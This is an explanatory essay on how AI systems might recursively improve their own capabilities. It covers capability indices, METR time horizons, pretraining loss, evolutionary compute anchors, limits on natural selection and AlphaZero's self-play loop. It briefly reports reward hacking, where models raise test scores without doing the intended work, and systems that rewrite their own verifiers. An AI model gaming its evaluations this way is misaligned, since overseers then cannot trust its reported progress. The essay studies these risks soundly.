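# How AI systems can improve their own general capabilities, and how fast

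## What self-improvement means and how it is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system improves itself when it, or its predecessor, helps make a lasting change that raises its capability. Self-improvement becomes recursive when the improved system works on the next improvement and does that work better than its predecessor did. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a still better machine. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

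Good also thought that people would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could design the first such machine. General capability means competence across many kinds of task, including ones that nobody trained or selected the system for. Good expected it to come from design, which means changing a system on the basis of reasoning about how it works. Evolution took another route, selection, which produces variants, tests them and keeps the best. A third route, learning, changes a single system step by step, from data or from feedback on its own behaviour.

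The speed of self-improvement depends heavily on which of these routes can produce general capability. If only selection over vast numbers of generations can do it, even a very clever machine would take a long time to improve itself. If learning or design is enough, improvement could take only as long as a training run. In practice, developers combine the routes. An engineer who reasons her way to a new training method still tests it against the old one and keeps whichever works better.

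### How a language model is built

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models. A primer from the Belfer Center defines them as deep learning models that generate and interpret text, typically by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build these models in stages, and an AI system could improve each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training program runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the correct next token more probable. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet very good at completing tasks.

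The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics and programming problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. A verifier is anything used to judge whether an output or a change is better, such as a game's rules, a unit test, a proof checker or a human judge.

Finally, developers wrap the model in a harness, the code that manages its search, memory, tools and checks. A model can fail a task in one harness and complete it in a better one with no change to its weights. Because a harness is ordinary software, a model can read and edit it in minutes, while a large pretraining run occupies a data centre for weeks or longer. The cycle time, from starting one improvement to being able to use it in making the next, therefore differs greatly between stages.

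### What changes, and who checks the change

The research literature has a word problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" covering very different ambitions. Their remedy is to ask what the system improves and who validates the improvement. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap of the field published in November 2026, make a similar division. Four targets cover most of the ground:

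- An answer. The model drafts, criticises and revises, while its weights and harness stay as they were.
- The harness. An agent rewrites its own prompts, tools, memory or code.
- The weights. The model generates problems, solutions or scores, and a training phase turns them into new weights.
- The research process. The system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and finds algorithms that go into later models.

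The verifier can also be a target of self-improvement, and Chen and colleagues, with good reason, give this work a separate category of 318 papers. A fixed outside test can be rerun at any time to check whether a system has improved, but if the system also rewrites the test, its rising scores may mean very little.

Revising an answer does not count as lasting self-improvement. If a model writes a program, finds a bug and fixes it, the same model will still start the same problem tomorrow from where it started today. Liu and colleagues base the distinction on which object gets updated, so saving the corrected program makes no difference, because the model is unchanged. A revision can still lead to a lasting change, for instance if developers train the model on its corrected answers or if the harness stores the lesson for later runs.

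Revision also improves output less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues describe a literary translation study of nine models and seven language pairs, in which revising mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and did much less for faithfulness to the original. Earlier work they cite found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Almost every new system in their survey therefore bases the criticism on something external, such as the result of running the code.

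Systems differ in who validates the changes. A person may review each change, an automatic signal may drive the loop while people audit the results and decide what to deploy, or the system may generate, validate and apply its own changes with no human review, which is called a closed loop. Nearly all of the survey's 1,250 papers use the second arrangement. However, the survey doesn't include work that the leading laboratories choose not to publish, and those laboratories are where one would expect the most closed loops.

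### The test for recursion

A system can keep getting better without getting any better at improving. Liu and colleagues make this precise by giving the improver its own symbol:

X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]

Here X(k) is version k of whatever is changing, Φ(k) is the feedback, and I(k) is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-improvement, X changes while the improver stays fixed. Recursion requires the improver to get better too, so even a long series of improvements in X does not establish recursion.

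In a hypothetical example, a steady system and a compounding system both score 100 on a test and have a cycle time of one month. The steady system gains 10 points every month. The compounding system also gains 10 points in the first month, but each new version is better at making improvements, so every later gain is 10% larger than the one before.

| Months elapsed | Steady system | Compounding system |
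|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 130 | 133 |
| 12 | 220 | 314 |
| 24 | 340 | 985 |

After three months, no noisy benchmark could distinguish a system whose gains compound from one that improves at a constant rate. Even after a year, the shape of the curve would not show whether the improver itself was getting better. The compounding system's curve would look the same if its improver never changed and its owners bought more chips every month. Progress might also follow a straight line because a better improver is working on problems that get harder at the same rate.

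The cleaner test is to give the original version and the version from eleven months later the same starting system to improve, with the same computing power and one month each. If both are equally good at making improvements, each will raise its score by 10 points. If the gains compound as in the table, the original will raise it by 10 points and the later version by about 28.5.

A one-off speed-up does not compound. If AI assistance permanently doubles a laboratory's pace, a system that was gaining 10 points a month gains 20 a month from then on. In *Updates from METR report*, a response to findings by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which in turn yields a more capable model. The loop can weaken at any stage, for example if the extra labour has to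 wait for computers to run its experiments. Davidson is unsure whether progress will compound, but he expects fully automated AI research to make it two to three times faster even if it doesn't, and he writes that "we can't handle" that milder outcome.

### Capability indices

The common measures of AI progress track how capable a system is. None directly measures how good it is at making the next system, so that has to be inferred.

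A single benchmark is useful only over a narrow range: weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later strong ones all score near the top. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI described a way round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and the same approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a sister index of mathematics, in which the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

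σ(a(j) × (θ(i) − b(j)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Because the tests overlap in the models that took them, two models can share a scale without ever having taken the same test.

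The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capability. On this scale, 20 points separate two models released a little over a year apart. The scale has no meaningful zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

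A single ECI score hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports an overall ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A model with a high score can also do disappointing office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

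The choice of tests affects the apparent speed of progress. Epoch AI found that models that reason at length before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models on ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A fourth measure, from a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The first three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may well have been slower.

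### The task time horizon

METR measures AI capability in terms of how long tasks take humans. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of success rate against human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the completion time at which the curve predicts an agent will succeed half the time.

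The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do every shorter task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

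By 2026, models were near the limit of what the test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks, so 16 hours is best read as a lower bound for the stronger models released since.

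The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. With the enlarged task set of January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and about 131 days since 2023. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

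Equal multiples of task length can also differ in how much difficulty they add. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated task difficulty from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that it barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

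The largest omission from METR's original tasks is messy work. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which also leaves room for reward hacking, where a model raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. METR therefore reviews suspicious runs. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

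Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the criticism much further, calculating that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from ECI are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because METR did not measure the long horizons, which are extrapolations, and because some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam also discusses. The direction of the gap looks solid, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

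### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text in pretraining, the first stage of building it. It is calculated on text from outside the training data, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, the loss is ln 4, about 1.39. At one half, it is about 0.69. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. The perplexity in these two cases is 4 and 2, as if the model were choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

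Loss needs no human judge and registers improvements too small to show up on a benchmark, so it is useful for tracking research progress. OpenAI published its own record of loss in November 2026. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, and any difference in how the text is divided into tokens must be corrected for. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning and without the harness, so it misses whatever those contribute. A fall of 0.05 is a real gain in prediction, but nobody can tell from it which new tasks the finished model will be able to do.

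## Biological evolution and whether general intelligence needs slow selection

Biological evolution is the only process apart from AI research that has produced general capability, and it took about 600 million years to get from the first neurons to humans. Some people conclude from this that general intelligence is very hard to find and that AI will need a search on a similar scale, while others conclude that natural selection is a poor way to search.

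### The evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt to put a number on that search. She wanted to know how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She had no direct way to find out, so she turned to quantities from biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains performed on the way to human beings. She estimated it from three numbers:

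1. Time. Animals with neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Population. Most human ancestors over that time were tiny, so she took the nematode, a small worm, as the average one, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any moment.
3. Computation per animal. A nematode's nervous system does the equivalent of about 10⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

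Together the worms perform 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the whole period that makes

10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to reach its peak, growing up takes 10²⁴ operations. The estimate for evolution is 10¹⁷ times larger. Much of the debate is over whether AI training is more like evolution or a single human lifetime.

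Cotra's other anchors fall in between. The genome anchor uses the amount of information in human DNA. Three neural network anchors assume a network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in how long it must act before anyone can tell how well it did.

| Anchor | Median estimate (operations) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
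| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than evolution did. The lifetime estimate is above 10²⁴ because machines learn less efficiently than children, and companies could already have afforded the lowest amounts of computation but had produced nothing transformative.

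Cotra thought it unlikely that AI would need as much compute as evolution used. Animal populations depend on food and space, and were probably far larger than an efficient search requires. Survival also depends a great deal on luck, whereas engineers can design tests that isolate the abilities they want. She pointed to AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which took about 10²³ operations to train. That is less compute than evolution used in one second, so if the evolution anchor were right, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals.

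The report is now mostly of historical interest. Cotra used these anchors and her assumptions about chip prices and budgets to estimate when someone could afford to train transformative AI. Her median was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100, and two years later she moved her own median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander credits the report with predicting the AI boom and being right about the scaling hypothesis, which holds that more compute reliably gives better models. But the report underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Cotra expected the compute required for a given result to halve every two to three years, while *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months.

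The evolution anchor has held up worst. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or two seconds of evolution by Cotra's accounting. The largest training runs of 2025 took perhaps a minute's worth. Her original question is still open because the economy hasn't been through a second industrial revolution yet, but models trained with roughly this much computation write software, prove theorems and translate between dozens of languages.

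These models learned from human writing, however, and evolution produced the humans who wrote it. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10²⁴ operations each, all of their thinking, including what went into the writing, comes to 10³⁵ operations, a millionth of evolution's total. But those people started with evolved brains. The record shows that AI doesn't have to repeat evolution's search when it can learn from human writing, but it is much weaker evidence about starting without it.

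Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole method in a 2021 essay. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody uses that figure to forecast how much power an AI will use. He saw no better reason to expect an AI's computation to match the brain's. His objection seems right about the specific numbers, but it leaves open a more useful question about why evolution needed so many operations.

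### Why selection is slow

Each trial in natural selection yields very little information. An animal's whole life produces a single number, the count of its offspring that survive to reproduce. That number is noisy, since even a healthy mouse can be eaten by an owl on its first night out, and it doesn't show which genes helped. The variants being tested come from mutation, which is random with respect to what the animal needs. In humans, each trial also takes about 25 years.

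Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence either. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out that greater intelligence can require more energy and delay an animal's maturity, and that these disadvantages may outweigh the benefits. Much selection acts on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have reliably killed their carriers keep recurring. A species can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer running an evolutionary search on a computer could avoid most of this waste.

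Information theory can measure how slowly natural selection works. One bit rules out half of the possibilities. Suppose, as Yudkowsky does in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, that two parents have 16 children and the population stays constant. On average, only two of the children reproduce. Going from 16 to 2 takes three halvings, so selection has supplied three bits. Those three bits are shared among all traits, including teeth, livers and brains, and some of them only remove new harmful mutations, which doesn't improve the design.

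### Sex and the speed limit

The physicist David MacKay argued in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) that sexual reproduction greatly raises the limit. In his simple model, a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives.

In asexual reproduction, a child is a copy of one parent plus some mutations. Selection that keeps one child in two adds at most about one bit of information per generation. If two good mutations arise in different families, one family eventually displaces the other, and the displaced family's mutation is lost.

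With sex, good bits from different families can end up in the same child. In a random population, the number of good bits averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The better half of a bell curve lies on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the middle, so one round of selection raises the average by

0.8 × √G/2 = 0.4 × √G good bits.

Mating then shuffles the genes, which restores most of the spread, and the next round works almost as well. For a genome with 10⁸ relevant bits, √G is 10,000, and the first round gains about 4,000 good bits, compared with about one for the asexual population.

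Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calls MacKay's model irrelevant to any real species. The model treats fitness as a sum, but Worden argues that real fitness is closer to a product. If a chain of chemical reactions in a cell depends on ten enzymes and one doesn't work, the other nine are no use. He defends a limit of about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per pair. For 16 offspring this gives the same three bits as Yudkowsky's example.

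Worden also works through the example of a hypothetical new sense organ that takes 40 bits of design and makes its owner 20% fitter. The chance of all 40 bits turning up together is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% in fitness. At the start of a stage, one animal in 16 has the right 4 bits by luck. Worden calculates that, with a 2% advantage, these animals' descendants need about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, so the design accumulates at about 0.03 bits per generation.

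Later mathematics sides with neither of them completely. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

Here N is the population size, whereas in Worden's formula it is the number of offspring. k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures, in bits, how much fitness varies between individuals. The old one-bit limits came from models with strong selection and no chance events. When selection on each gene is weak, a population can gain up to N times as much for the same variation in fitness. Many real traits do depend on many genes with small effects, so MacKay's adding-up is less absurd than Worden suggests. With a population of 10,000 and modest variation (C = 0.03), the bound is 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human ancestors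 sustained anything like that rate for long.

Even the generous figure allows little new design in the human brain. The brain's rapid growth took about two million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. One bit per generation would allow 80,000 bits of new design, or 10 kilobytes. At 600 bits per generation, the total would be 6 megabytes for the whole body, including the brain. Worden infers that at most a few percent of the human brain's design is new since the split from other primates, and that the rest of the difference is mainly size. His percentage depends on his disputed limit, but it's hard to see how selection could have redesigned the brain from scratch in the time available.

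### What gradient descent does differently

A neural network in training learns far more from each trial than evolution does. After every batch of text, the training program works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and by how much. It then adjusts all the weights at once, a method called gradient descent. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates these effects, takes about twice as much computation as running the model on the text.

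Getting the same information by trial and error would mean changing one weight at a time and rerunning the model after each change to see whether the loss fell. A model with a billion weights would need a billion reruns per step. The feedback is also much denser than in natural selection. Every token in the text is a test with a known answer, so the text a person reads in an hour supplies well over ten thousand tests, whereas an animal gets one result at the end of its life.

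Unlike selection, gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly with the weights, and it needs somebody to choose the network's architecture, the training data and the score. Researchers still make many of those choices by selection, and program search guided by language models automates some of that work. But this selection involves fairly few decisions, among variants that somebody had a reason to try, and it doesn't have to find billions of weights.

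### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution didn't find the brain's connections one by one either, because the genome is too small to list them. *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has nearly 10¹¹ neurons, so naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits. Cotra uses an estimate of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. A complete wiring list would therefore take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome holds.

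The genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, rather than all the details. In humans, learning fills in many of those details. Nobody is born knowing Portuguese or long division, and no gene for either could have spread in the time since they appeared.

Zador thinks animals learn much less than AI researchers assume and inherit most of their abilities through evolution. Spiders hunt without lessons and a colt walks within hours of birth, so short genetic rules can evidently produce a lot of behaviour with little or no learning. If he is right, comparing a training run with a single human lifetime underestimates the compute needed, because the run also has to make up for what a baby inherits. That is one of Cotra's reasons for putting the lifetime anchor well above 10²⁴.

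The bottleneck also suggests a shortcut, which Cotra considered as the genome anchor. If evolution's main achievement was a good learner that fits into 750 megabytes, perhaps researchers could look for something equally compact. She was sceptical because, by her calculation, if the shortcut worked, training a mouse-scale system to learn new video games quickly would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020, and nobody had managed it.

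Instead, a learner emerged without anyone specifically searching for one. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a network of 175 billion weights trained to predict text, could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Ordinary gradient descent on a network that was far from compact had produced some of the quick learning that Cotra expected to need long and expensive training.

### Culture

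Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies. Humans pass on much of what they learn, and this accumulation works much faster than selection. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the locals, but they lacked generations of knowledge about which plants to eat and how to prepare them.

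Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or 480 generations. Since then, selection could have added 480 bits to the human design at one bit per generation, or about 290,000 bits at the optimistic rate of 600. A long textbook has around 500,000 letters, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter. A student who reads that textbook in one term can therefore take in more bits than selection could have added to the species since farming began. A bit of text and a bit of inherited brain design aren't equivalent, but the change from villages to semiconductor factories happened far too fast for selection to explain it.

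A language model gets this inheritance in a single pretraining run that lasts weeks or months, without needing the years a human generation takes to grow up.

### A lucky planet

Many people take the fact that evolution produced general intelligence as evidence that engineers will too. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments of this kind. The argument from problem difficulty is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to build if a blind process produced it. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that fast enough computers could rerun evolution's search.

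They estimated how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. All the insects in the world have about 10²⁴ neurons, and other animals bring the total to perhaps 10²⁵. Simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending mostly on how much detail the simulated neurons need. The total for the year would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, and Cotra's later figure is near the bottom of that range. The best supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and even a century of Moore's law (the long-run trend of ever cheaper computing) would not have closed the gap. Avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computation needed, but they could not tell whether the saving would be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

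The animals would also need an environment, and simulating a realistic one could take far more computation than simulating their brains. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the environment would have to be realistic. A comment in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* similarly suggests that the AI might just play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

Both arguments assume that evolution would usually produce intelligence on a planet like Earth, but Earth's history is poor evidence for that. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produced an intelligent species, anyone asking how likely intelligence is to evolve would live on one of those planets. They would see that it had evolved there, just as they would if it were common. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

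How much this weakens the arguments depends on an unsettled question about probability. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. A universe where intelligence evolves easily has far more observers, so their own existence is strong evidence that they live in one. Some philosophers distrust this argument because it settles a question about biology without any biological evidence. The Self-Sampling Assumption limits the random pick to observers who actually exist. On that view, their existence alone is little evidence either way, and the evidence has to come from the details of the evolutionary record.

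The most useful evidence comes from animals that are not human ancestors, because the selection effect ensures only that observers find intelligence in their own lineage, however unlikely it was to evolve. In a set of slides, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants. Their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm, and octopus intelligence evolved separately from the vertebrate kind. Getting from a flatworm to a clever animal is therefore probably not very hard. The step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might still be a fluke, and so might the flatworm's nervous system, if it was unusually good to build on. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the Self-Sampling Assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, though the evolutionary record rules out many particular ways in which that could be true.

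AI research has since produced evidence without this problem. People would exist to ask the question whether or not neural networks worked, so a selection effect can't explain why training them produces broad competence. The results of the past few years are now better evidence about the prospects of AI than anything in the fossil record.

### The argument over human origins

The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago, which is only about 1% of the time since the first neurons appeared. Since then, brain size in the human line has more than tripled, and humans have landed on the moon. Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Quintin Pope have each drawn a different lesson about AI from this.

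Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asks how much a mind can gain by using its abilities to improve itself. It argues that if each further gain in intelligence took much more search than the one before, the step from ape to human would have taken ordinary natural selection much longer than the few million years it did. Natural selection also did not improve along the way, because the mutations of clever hominids were as random as those of their ancestors. An AI could use its gains to redesign itself, so Yudkowsky expects its progress to be faster still.

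The timing is solid, and the small amount of new brain design fits his view that modest changes can have large effects. The inference about returns is shakier. Once hominids lived in groups that talked and schemed, being slightly cleverer may have benefited an individual much more than before. Selection for intelligence would then have become stronger, so the speed of the change would not show how easy each improvement was to find. Anatomically modern humans also spent most of the past 300,000 years as foragers, and the later progress that took them to the moon did not come from a recent improvement in the brain.

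Hanson, an economist, starts from that last point. He debated the matter with Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2008 blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson thinks capability comes mostly from a huge stock of small, specific insights that many people find and share, and only rarely from one deep insight into how minds work. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each of these enormous accelerations spread over many people and places. He expects AI to develop in the same way, so that no single system gets far ahead by rewriting itself.

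Hanson's account of where human capability came from is persuasive, but it's less clear that it implies slow progress. If progress consists of many small insights, its speed depends on how many competent workers are looking for them and how quickly they can test their ideas. AI systems that can do research would greatly increase the number of workers. His argument is stronger against one machine leaving everyone else behind than against rapid progress overall.

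Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues use the term "sharp left turn" for a feared sudden jump in AI capability like the one in human history. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Pope argues that the human jump came from a peculiarity of how animals learn. A brain that makes one small update per second makes about a billion in a lifetime, while its lineage goes through a single round of selection. For hundreds of millions of years, nearly everything animals learned was lost when they died. Human capability took off when people began to pass on their learning, because each generation could then build on what earlier ones had learned.

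Pope argues that AI training has never lost knowledge between generations in this way. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, developers copy the weights perfectly, and a new model starts out with humanity's written knowledge. The leap from apes to humans is therefore no reason to expect a similar leap midway through a training run.

The first half of this argument fits the information calculations well. Selection was slow, learning was fast, and culture let learning accumulate. Pope's claim about AI holds for pretraining but less well for models in use, which lose what they work out during a task unless the harness or further training preserves it. This loss is similar to the loss of individual learning before culture, though smaller, and developers are working hard to eliminate it.

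Pope names two ways AI progress could still speed up sharply. AI systems could contribute to AI research, or they could deliberately seek out or produce training data that makes them more capable. Neither depends on AI development resembling evolution, and developers can try both within a single training run or research project.

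## How AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play in hours

By 2017 a program that produced all of its own training data had reached superhuman strength at Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid and compete to surround more territory. An earlier program, AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo learned from records of human games before playing against itself. In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned without human records, and that December AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that they wanted to avoid relying on human knowledge because it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

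Neither program is current, but they are still the clearest case of a closed self-improvement loop. Each started from random weights, generated games, scored them by the rules and trained on the results, all without human intervention.

### The loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The search explores possible continuations, using the network's outputs to choose which ones to explore further.

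Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it simulates 1,600 continuations and records π, the share of them that began with each move.
2. When the game ends, the rules settle who won. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
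3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. The new network guides the search in the next batch of games.

The cycle works because π is usually better than p. A network may miss that a group of stones is in danger, but a few moves later the stones have been captured and the position is easier to evaluate. Search looks ahead to such positions and uses their evaluations to choose the current move. Training the network on the search results then helps it recognise the danger next time without looking ahead.

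Training minimises this loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, and it trains the network to evaluate positions. The second term, a sum over all moves a, trains the network to choose moves and is smallest when its probabilities equal those of the search. The third term discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games. In it, θ stands for the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). The search relies on the network's evaluations of positions, so without real results from finished games the program would mostly be training on its own guesses.

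### One position in numbers

Suppose a position has three legal moves. For each simulation, the search picks the move with the highest value of

Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average forecast from the simulations that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of simulations so far and k sets how much to explore. With k = 1, the situation after 16 simulations might be:

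| Move | P | n | Q | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network gave A the highest probability, but B has turned out better, so the next simulation follows B. It continues until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined, which the network evaluates at, say, 0.60. B's average rises to 0.35. If the averages then stay the same, 100 simulations will be divided roughly 20, 79 and 1 among the three moves, so π will be 0.20, 0.79 and 0.01.

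Suppose the network's forecast for this position was 0.1 and the player went on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and the move term is 1.08, for a total of 1.89, leaving out the small penalty on the weights. If training moves the probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the forecast to 0.2, the total falls to 1.53. The next search from this position will start with a better estimate of B and can use more of its simulations to explore what happens after it.

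Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently developed the same idea for Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. They trained a network to imitate a plain tree search until the two were about equally strong. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. They also found that the gain per cycle is limited by how much stronger the search is than the network and how much of that advantage the network can learn.

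In AlphaGo Zero, the network with search remained far stronger than the network alone throughout training. After 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The network evidently still had much to learn from the search, which suggests that the limit was its capacity to learn.

### What the programs achieved

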